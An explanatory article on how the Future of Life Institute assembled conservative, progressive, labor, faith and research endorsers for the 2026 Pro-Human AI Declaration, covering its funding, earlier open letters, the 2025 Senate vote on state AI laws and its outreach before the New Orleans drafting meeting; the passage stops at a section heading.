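# How the Future of Life Institute built a right-left-faith-labor coalition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration

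## The declaration and the institute behind it

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a statement of 33 principles on how companies and governments should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published it on 4 March 2026 with the backing of conservative broadcasters, progressive groups, labor unions, faith organizations, parents' groups and AI researchers. More than 40 organizations supported it on the first day. In December 2026 its website listed 908 people and 313 organizations as endorsers.

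Members of the coalition drafted the text at several gatherings and ratified it in January 2026 at a closed meeting in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) convened them and facilitated the drafting. The preamble describes a choice between two paths. On the first, the "race to replace", machines replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and in decision-making, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. On the second, people keep control of AI tools and use them to extend what they can do. FLI's PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists things at risk on the first path, from national security and civil liberties to childhood, family, faith and community, so a general, a civil-rights lawyer and a pastor could each find one of their own concerns in it.

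The principles fall under five themes. "Keeping Humans in Charge" is about control: people, and not the systems they build, must have the last word. "Avoiding Concentration of Power" is about economics and politics, with principles titled "No AI Monopolies", "Shared Prosperity" and "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions". "Protecting the Human Experience" concerns what AI products may do to children, families and communities. "Human Agency and Liberty" concerns the freedom of the individual in a society that runs more and more on AI. The last theme, "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies", is about who answers for the damage when a product does harm. Announcing the text for FLI, Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, picked out three of the more concrete demands: no legal personhood for AI systems, labels that tell people whether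 they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain grave harms. (The report by the news agency AFP that appeared as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) has 34 principles, which is a miscount.)

The declaration has no legal force, since no legislature or agency adopted it and endorsing it creates no duty a court could enforce. Its supporters meant it as a first step toward law. Randi Weingarten, a teachers' union leader who helped draft it, told the reporter Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that if the government would not act, people had to force it to, and "you start with a statement of principles."

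### Superintelligence and federal preemption

Two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, come up constantly in the politics around the declaration. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all of them; Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it more briefly as "vastly more capable than humans". Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, told AFP that a few very powerful companies openly want to build superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job." "By definition" is too strong, because a machine that outthinks every nurse may still cost more than a nurse or lack hands, or patients may refuse it. But Tegmark's focus on jobs does explain how a term from the AI safety literature could come to interest a trade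 union.

Under the U.S. constitutional doctrine of federal preemption, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole subject. For AI, preemption means a national law or order that stops the states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. A presidential order is weaker than a federal statute because a president cannot repeal a state's law, though he can direct federal agencies to fight it. AI companies complain that facing different rules in every state slows them down, and they have put money behind the complaint. According to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which then held over $51 million. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee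 that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

FLI has a stake in states' freedom to legislate on AI. Its main American effort in 2024 centered on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Labor unions, AI experts and well-known entertainers supported it, but the governor vetoed it.

### The best-known endorsers

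Steve Bannon was chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House and hosts the podcast *War Room*. Glenn Beck, another conservative broadcaster, founded Blaze Media. Ralph Nader became known as a consumer advocate and has run for president several times from the left. Weingarten is president of the American Federation of Teachers, one of the largest unions in the country. Richard Branson, a British billionaire, founded the Virgin Group. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems.

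Accounts of the declaration differ on what Susan Rice did in government. She served Barack Obama as ambassador to the United Nations and then, from 2013 to 2017, as national security adviser. Under Joe Biden, she ran the White House Domestic Policy Council from 2021 to 2023. NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) mistakenly describes her as Biden's national security adviser, a post Jake Sullivan held in those years. Hardin correctly calls her a "former US National Security Advisor" but doesn't name the president she served.

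On its website, FLI features Mustafa Suleyman beside Bengio, Bannon and Rice. He is an odd fit because he runs the AI division of Microsoft, one of the companies in the race, though he had used similar language before. *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* (Shehadi, 2025) reports his call for limits that would keep the technology under human control.

Bannon and Weingarten agree on very little else in American politics, and Rice served two presidents whom Beck spent years attacking on air. This raises the questions of why they all accepted one text and how much their agreement is worth. A public figure risks little by signing a statement of principles, and if everybody can sign a principle, they may each be reading it differently. Any answer also has to account for FLI, which brought the camps together.

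### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives its stated mission as steering powerful new technologies toward benefiting living things and away from "extreme large-scale risks." Most of its work concerns AI. FLI lobbied for years over the European Union's AI Act, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and funds research. It also convenes a panel of experts to grade the safety practices of the leading AI companies. In the first round, in 2024, the panel judged that the companies aiming for AGI had no adequate strategy for keeping such systems under human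 control.

Tegmark and Aguirre have led the institute together, though their titles have changed. Tegmark signed its report on 2024 as president and Aguirre as executive director. By March 2026 Aguirre was president and chief executive, and AFP introduced Tegmark as founder and chair. The staff is small for the attention the institute gets, with a little over 35 full-time people in the United States and Europe. Outside AI policy, FLI is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their strongest systems for six months. It has bitter critics in Silicon Valley and the White House, who call its work "doomerism" and say it would slow innovation and hand the lead in AI to China.

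The Future of Life Institute is also well funded. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that it spent $46.2 million and took in $45.4 million. It had spent $17.4 million the year before, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. More than half of the 2025 spending, $26.7 million, went to grants for other charities. The institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than it spent on payroll.

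Grants on that scale connect FLI to people across the field, including journalists who cover it. The reporter who wrote the NBC News article held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received FLI money. NBC disclosed this in a note under the article and said neither organization had any input in the reporting.

According to the auditors, one donor supplied 99% of FLI's income for the year. They do not name the donor at that point, but a later note in the same accounts records $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with FLI's executive director on its board. All other contributions that year came to less than $37,000. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings, records a grant of $162.6 million from FLI to establish Lightcone. The profile dates the grant to 2025, which cannot be right, since all of FLI's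 grants to charities that year came to a sixth of that amount. Almost all of FLI's income therefore comes from money that it once held itself and placed in a sister organization.

Most of that fortune very probably came from a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that had begun as a joke. FLI sold the tokens for around $500 million. Buterin has since said he expected them to fetch $10 million to $25 million at most. On its website's *Finances* page, FLI calls him its largest donor "by far", describes the gift as unconditional, and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Elon Musk funded FLI's first grant program shortly after the institute was founded. FLI now refuses money from the big technology companies, from any company trying to build AGI (it names Anthropic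 and Musk's own SpaceXAI) and from governments.

This position helped FLI convene unions and churches, because it could truthfully tell them that no AI company was paying for the exercise, and it did not need to ask them for money. The same arrangement leaves FLI answerable to few people. A five-member board decides its positions, and even Buterin, whose gift made the institute wealthy, has no control over it. In March 2026, the month of the declaration, he said publicly that he was no longer closely aligned with FLI. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that he objected to FLI's move from a broad agenda on existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, to cultural and political advocacy around AI. The declaration, which Bannon and the teachers' union both signed, is a fair example of what he meant.

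### What a charity may do in an election year

The declaration appeared eight months before the November 2026 midterm elections, and American tax law limits what FLI can do in an election. FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, so it pays no federal income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* bars it from supporting or opposing any candidate for public office, directly or indirectly. The ban covers donations to campaign funds and public statements made on the organization's behalf for or against a candidate. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its tax exemption and owe excise taxes. It may still hold public forums, publish voter guides and register voters, provided that it favors no candidate.

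As a 501(c)(3), FLI cannot campaign for candidates, but it can campaign for ballot initiatives, which voters in many states decide directly. Nguyen was wrong to write that it could do neither. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention* states that a 501(c)(3) may even give money to a committee that supports or opposes a ballot measure. The gift counts as lobbying, which a charity may do as long as it does not become a substantial part of its activities. Within the same limit, FLI can also lobby for bills in Congress.

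The ban on supporting candidates also applies to churches. Two churches and two religious nonprofits had sued the IRS, and the government joined them in asking a federal court in Texas to approve a settlement that would have freed the two churches from the ban. The court dismissed the case on 31 March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement*. Labor unions come under a different section of the tax code and may endorse candidates, as the teachers' union regularly does. Bannon and Beck, speaking for themselves, may back any candidate.

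Coalition members differed widely in how freely they could act in the election, and FLI, which had convened them, was among the least free. It could not back candidates as Leading the Future did. It could publish a text that named no candidates, collect signatures for it and pay to advertise its ideas. FLI had been issuing public statements of this kind for most of its existence.

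## From expert letters to cross-party statements, 2017 to 2025

In January 2017 FLI brought more than 100 leading figures from universities and companies to Asilomar, a conference center on the Californian coast, to find out whether the people building AI shared a vision for it. FLI's staff had condensed published reports into a list of candidate principles and surveyed the guests about it in advance. At the conference, small groups revised the list, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle, and everyone then gave an opinion on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

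Nguyen names Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the industry supporters of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), along with representatives of Google, Intel and Apple. The principles' web page shows 5,720 signatures. An older tally on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others.

Most of the principles were aims that a company could accept without changing its plans, such as making AI systems safe and benefiting as many people as possible. "Race Avoidance" was more demanding. Developers were to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but nobody was assigned to check whether they did. The final principle accepted that someone might build superintelligence and required only that it serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity, rather than a single state or organization.

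Some of the worries that later brought in the unions were already present at Asilomar. One principle is titled "Shared Prosperity", a phrase FLI's coalition reused in 2026. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed the principles, told FLI that he was much more worried about job loss than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

Others often quoted the principles, and a 2023 California Legislature resolution lists all 23. Companies that changed course because of them are much harder to find, and by 2023 FLI had concluded that the planning and care its guests had agreed on were not happening.

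### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the developers and independent experts would write common safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The pause would not apply to other AI research. FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with the economic disruption.

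FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, whereas the Asilomar principles had come out of a conference. The other signers first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) counts more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers after nine days. The total eventually reached 31,810. The Decoder highlighted Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the company Stability AI, the AI critic Gary Marcus and three DeepMind researchers. The letter leaked before FLI was ready, pranksters added people who had never signed, and FLI had to tighten its checks. A pause would have held back Musk's competitors more than him. He had just founded his own AI company, xAI, and had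 not yet announced it, as AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes in a footnote.

The signatories were still mostly scientists and businesspeople, but parts of the text would have suited a rally speech by either Bannon or Nader. FLI asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

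FLI did not yet regard the companies as opponents. It said publicly that the laboratories probably wanted a pause and kept going only because each feared the others. If so, a joint commitment would have let them all stop. None of the leading laboratories paused, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) describes the call as one that Silicon Valley "did not heed". FLI may still have been right about what the executives privately wanted, since people who all want to stop can fail to coordinate. But a letter from respected colleagues was not enough to make them pause.

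Politicians were more receptive. FLI testified in Congress and took part in the AI hearings organized by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. It also began looking for co-signers elsewhere. In October 2023 it published a letter on licensing AI with Encode Justice, a youth organization. In February 2024 it issued an appeal on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI with The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures. The appeal collected 2,672 signatures. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland who chaired The Elders at the time, also signed FLI's next major statement.

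### Aguirre's break with industry

Anthony Aguirre told Filan (2025) that in FLI's early years it was possible to get the heads of several laboratories into one room and have them "smiling and agreeing with each other". By February 2025, he said, they were "bitter rivals", and some were more or less enemies. FLI had opposed autonomous and nuclear weapons before the pause letter, but Aguirre thought the letter went more directly against what the major companies wanted, and FLI had done more advocacy since then.

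A year later Aguirre gave Nguyen a fuller explanation. He said that people who had once been FLI's colleagues now ran large corporations, and were trying to reach AGI before their rivals and satisfy their shareholders before dealing with safety. Apart from "the overall mass of humanity", he said, only the US government could have put meaningful limits on them. But the government was now backing the companies and wanted them unrestrained, so in his view each company's only real threat was the other companies.

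Competition between companies explains why FLI stopped expecting them to restrain themselves, but not why it sought out pastors and union leaders, since it could still lobby for regulation. In the 2025 interview, Aguirre called for a mandatory license for the most powerful systems, with independent safety checks before release, as for aircraft and medicines. But licensing needs a willing government, and once he had given up on Washington too, the public was the only force left on his list.

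Aguirre attributes most of the change to the companies, which is only partly fair. A company whose declared goal is AGI could endorse the Asilomar principles without giving anything up, but it could hardly sign a demand to halt its main project. As FLI asked for more, it would have lost the executives even if the executives had stayed on good terms with one another. By the New Orleans meeting, FLI was deliberately excluding the industry.

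### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025 several of FLI's later partners were on the same side of a fight in Congress. The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI while it worked out a national law. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Some of them had not known the ban was in the 940-page bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted this two weeks after the House vote and said she would have voted no if she had known.

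Ted Cruz of Texas, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, led the Senate effort to ban state regulation of AI. Under his version, states had to hold off on regulating AI to get a share of a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording put the whole $42 billion federal broadband expansion program at risk. The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the ban. It was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

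By late June, The Texas Tribune (2025) was reporting a "rare alliance" of Democrats and hardline Republicans against the AI moratorium. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the governors.

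Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had been the ban's best-known Republican critic. They cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and other general subjects, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That condition undid most of the exemption, because a law written to deal with AI nearly always burdens AI more than other things. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, concluded that the compromise would probably not even protect the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, which Blackburn wanted to save.

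Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a long list of objections to the deal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The mix of objectors resembled the 2026 coalition. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for fraud and negligence. The American Civil Liberties Union was concerned about discrimination in housing, credit and employment. The list also included Public Citizen, the consumer group that Nader founded; the media ministry of the United Church of Christ; the Writers Guild of America East; and several children's groups. The two Democrats also quoted Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the Trump administration, from Bannon's show.

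Davis had persuaded Bannon to give the first hour of *War Room* on 30 June to the ban, and the two attacked it all day. They asked listeners to contact their senators, offered Blackburn their support if she walked away from the deal, and pressed Trump's staff to keep him quiet. That evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal and filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the ban altogether. In the U.S. Senate text, the amendment's one operative line strikes section 40012 from the bill. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, as Record Vote 363, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

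Far fewer senators had fought the ban than the 99 who voted to remove it. On the morning of 30 June, the Republicans seemed to have enough votes to keep it. Opponents needed four Republicans to join the Democrats, and by late evening they had Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Susan Collins. When Trump had still said nothing in the early hours of the next morning, the rest of the party had no reason to defend a ban they could no longer save.

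Accounts differ on how much Bannon contributed. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, cites Republican staffers and lobbyists who gave him and Davis all the credit, and FLI's head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek, told her that events "basically went down" as the two men described. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed the senator's mind. Davis's own figure, 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people, comes to 90 per senator if evenly spread, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) spreads the credit more widely, to governors, state legislators, attorneys general, faith organizations, unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. This account is more plausible, because the governors and attorneys general had made opposition respectable for Republicans well before Bannon's broadcast. Van Beek's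 comment does show that, eight months before the declaration, an FLI official was already telling the press that Bannon had won a fight that mattered to FLI.

The opponents could vote or lobby for the same deletion without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Greene objected to a violation of states' rights, Davis to companies that he said would steal copyrighted work and "cancel conservatives", and the West Coast dockworkers' union to automation in ports and warehouses. Writing a program they all supported would be harder, and nobody in the fight had tried.

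The ban's supporters tried again in the autumn, when Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. They dropped the idea in early December because too many of their own members objected. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The groups that had won in July therefore still faced the threat of preemption when they arrived in New Orleans less than a month later.

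### Religious leaders on AI

In May 2025 two evangelical pastors who had advised Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, welcomed useful AI tools in an open letter to him and warned against autonomous machines smarter than people. That month the newly elected Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI was one reason he chose his name. The previous Leo had written the Catholic Church's best-known defense of workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as a comparable challenge to human dignity, justice and labor.

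FLI was also courting religious audiences. Aguirre told the G20 Interfaith Forum, a network of religious groups that addresses the governments of the large economies, that many companies were explicitly trying to replace human abilities when they could be building tools to extend them. The forum's write-up, *Keep the Future Human*, has a heading about a "Race Toward Replacement", which is close to the phrase "race to replace" in the declaration's preamble. The forum's association later endorsed the declaration.

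### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence, signed by scientists, broadcasters and clergy. (FLI's website now dates the press release 27 March 2026, but *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) covered the launch the day it happened.) The single-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

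The second condition was new for FLI. In 2017, FLI had required only that the builders of superintelligence serve humanity, and in 2023 only that experts be confident of its safety. Now the public could block a system even if every scientist considered it safe. This gave broadcasters and bishops as good a reason to sign as computer scientists had.

FLI did not specify how either condition would be met, such as how many scientists make a consensus or whether a poll, an election or an act of Congress would count as buy-in. It was also inconsistent about what it wanted to ban. The preface to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release sets the lower bar of "most", which companies would reach sooner.

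That left signers room to interpret the sentence differently, as some did in the launch material. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on*, quotes Russell saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters". Russell's position allows superintelligence once it is safe, but proof of safety would not obviously answer Moore's objection that building it is immoral. Both men could sign because the sentence doesn't say what should happen after its two conditions are met. Bernie Sanders removed that ambiguity when he proposed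 a permanent ban in September 2026, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

The prominent signatories came from a wider range of backgrounds than those of any earlier FLI letter. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, signed with Bannon, Beck, Rice, Branson and Wozniak. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI. Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am drew the headlines. FLI advertised five Nobel laureates, including Beatrice Fihn, although the 2017 peace prize went to the anti-nuclear campaign she led and not to her personally.

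In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute asked who could have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. According to its preface, the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and prominent people oppose rushing toward superintelligence. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A conservative pastor may privately dislike the race to superintelligence and assume that only Californian academics agree. Once the pastor sees Beck's name on the list, and knows that other pastors can see it too, speaking out becomes less risky.

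The public could also sign. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, soon reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signers the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety. One copy of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's list of letters later showed 134,015, more than four times the total for the pause letter. These totals reflect how widely an online form circulated. The prominent signers mattered more to what came next, because other public figures considering whether to sign could see who else had signed.

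In a national poll that FLI released the same day, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because the other 95% include people who want mild rules and people with no opinion. The more direct question produced a 64% majority, which is still a good result for FLI. But that question described the ban in its most agreeable form, as a wait for scientists to declare the technology safe, and respondents did not have to weigh it against slower medical progress or a Chinese lead.

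### What the 2026 list inherited

Many of the declaration's well-known endorsers came from this earlier list. When FLI launched the declaration in March 2026, Hardin singled out eleven individual endorsers. Seven of them were already named in the press release for the October statement: Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore, Kim, Bengio and Russell. Branson and Acemoglu also signed both texts. The overlap may be larger, since the October release names only a few dozen of the signers. Bannon and Rice had therefore signed the same FLI text several months before the New Orleans meeting. That text's signers already included conservative media figures, evangelical leaders, former national security officials and AI scientists.

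Labor was the largest addition. The October release lists several actors but no union or union leader. In March, the American Federation of Teachers endorsed the declaration, as did SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body from the AFL-CIO. FLI had sided with unions on California's SB 1047 in 2024, but no union had put its name to one of FLI's major statements. The organized left, including Progressive Democrats of America and Public Citizen, was also new. Rice is a Democrat, but from the party's foreign-policy establishment. Parents' groups such as Parents RISE! also joined in 2026, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

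Most of these newcomers signed as organizations. The people FLI promoted in October had signed in their own names, and several were famous enough for their signatures to make news. Moore signed as an individual in October, and in March his Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the declaration. A union or church network has members to inform, staff who can lobby and leaders who must defend the decision. Such organizations also have their own demands, on wages, schools or family life, which a one-sentence ban on superintelligence did not mention.

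## How the participants were chosen and the text was agreed, late 2025 to January 2026

By the time of the New Orleans meeting, FLI employed three people whose main job was to work with churches and unions. William Jones had the longest record. He leads FLI's religions initiative, according to FLI's *William Jones*, and the initiative's earliest guest essays date from May 2024. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* says the work is needed because about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, but discussions of AI strategy largely leave out their views. In 2024 and 2025, Jones or Tegmark met religious leaders in Cambridge, Washington, the Vatican, Nigeria and Kenya.

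Three of the 2025 events contributed more directly to the coalition. In May, Tegmark sat on a panel about religious liberty at the Catholic University of America with Johnnie Moore, who used the event to launch the evangelical letter on AI to President Trump. In September, Tegmark joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in a Vatican working group led by Paolo Benanti. Their appeal to Pope Leo XIV included a prohibition on developing superintelligence, almost six weeks before FLI published its own one-sentence statement calling for one. In November, Latter-day Saint scholars, technologists and church leaders met in Salt Lake City to discuss AI risks in terms of their theology. Organized Intelligence, a new group with FLI support, coordinated the meeting, and Jones gave the welcome remarks. Less than three months later, three people from Latter-day Saint organizations were on the guest list for New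 Orleans.

Jones also wrote for religious readers. In *God, Humanity and AI*, Jones (2025) warned Seventh-day Adventists not to assume that "the tech people" were taking care of the bigger risks, because the chief executives leading the way had "some strange ideas".

Brian Boyd, a moral theologian, is the Future of Life Institute's U.S. Faith Liaison (*Brian J. A. Boyd*). He told Camosy in *One theologian's work on a Catholic approach to AI* that he flew most weeks, meeting, for example, evangelicals in California or Episcopalians in North Carolina to learn their hopes and fears about AI.

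Wes McEnany has the equivalent job with unions. Before joining FLI, he was deputy labor policy director for the Senate committee that handles labor law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wes McEnany*. He had also spent more than a decade organizing healthcare workers at the Service Employees International Union and had launched the campaign that helped establish a union at Google. Union officials wary of MIT physicists could therefore talk to someone who knew their work. In May 2026, FLI in turn signed a letter urging Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation, which the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute was one of the letter's four lead organizations.

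### Grants to future guests and signers

FLI also spent money on these constituencies, inviting proposals in early 2025 for a program of up to $5 million to involve unions, religious groups and the wider public in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* justified the program by arguing that many lawmakers understood the risks of AI but did not believe their voters were worried, and that the debate had remained "something of a closed shop" of executives, policymakers and think tanks. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $500,000. FLI preferred applicants who employed professional organizers, promised to consider groups from across the political spectrum, and warned that overly partisan projects were unlikely to succeed.

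The funded projects included work with unions, a campaign to build "parent power" on AI safety, and a bipartisan framework led by young people. This mix roughly resembles the later coalition, although the call for proposals came a year before New Orleans and did not mention a declaration.

At least six people on the New Orleans guest list worked for organizations or projects that FLI had funded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes a grant that two of those organizations shared to write teaching materials about AI for evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. Organized Intelligence received its support through a $174,000 grant, recorded in FLI's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). FLI's *2025 Grants* also covers projects at the Foresight Institute,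 which promotes hopeful visions of technology, and the film company HITRECORD.

The largest known grant to a signer was $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). FLI lists the grant under 2025, so the award came before the declaration.

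This does not prove that FLI bought anyone's agreement. Foundations naturally fund people who already share their concerns, and a think tank devoted to marriage and child welfare has its own reasons to dislike chatbots that pose as companions. But when a group depends on FLI for part of its budget, its support is not fully independent evidence of how widely FLI's views are shared.

### Tegmark's invitations and the trial meeting in Manhattan

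Tegmark handled important invitations himself. The participants who spoke to Nguyen said he had invited them, and Randi Weingarten said she and her colleagues had talked with him at length over several months. Her union, the American Federation of Teachers, already had its own "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools, and she found them remarkably close to FLI's thinking. She helped draft the declaration but could not come to New Orleans, so some of the drafting must have happened outside the meeting. Nguyen doesn't report which principles she worked on.

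On the right, Tegmark invited Joe Allen, who had covered technology for Bannon's *War Room* and is now a senior fellow at Humans First, an advocacy group. Allen first attended a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan, which Nguyen calls a "proof-of-concept meeting". She doesn't give its date or attendance. It was probably meant to test whether people from hostile camps could discuss AI without arguing over other issues, and FLI evidently liked the result enough to repeat it on a larger scale.

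The Manhattan meeting may also have been one of the drafting sessions. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the declaration in "multiple in-person workshops", ratified it in New Orleans and finalized it afterwards. Marianna Richardson, the G20 Interfaith Forum's communications director, writes in the Forum's account of the New Orleans sessions that FLI asked the participants to identify principles and wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting. The two accounts differ slightly, but both can be true if the participants worked on an existing draft. They could hardly have written 33 principles from nothing in two days at most.

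### The date of the New Orleans meeting

Nguyen places the meeting at a Marriott hotel in "early January", but FLI dates it to 26-28 January 2026. FLI's dates appear on the event's web page, which includes the text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and at the top of FLI's PDF of the declaration. The Institute for Family Studies reposted Nguyen's opening paragraphs verbatim, so its version is not independent evidence for the earlier date.

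FLI's dates are much better supported. The event page lists details for guests, including check-in from 3 to 6 p.m. and a reception that evening, and people booking flights would have noticed a three-week error. The meeting therefore took place more than six weeks after Trump's December order against state AI laws, whereas Nguyen's dating would put it within a month of the order.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said little in public at the time. Its newsletter looking back on January, *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), covered Davos, advertisements in ChatGPT and a job opening at FLI, but not New Orleans.

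### No companies, no guest list, no attribution

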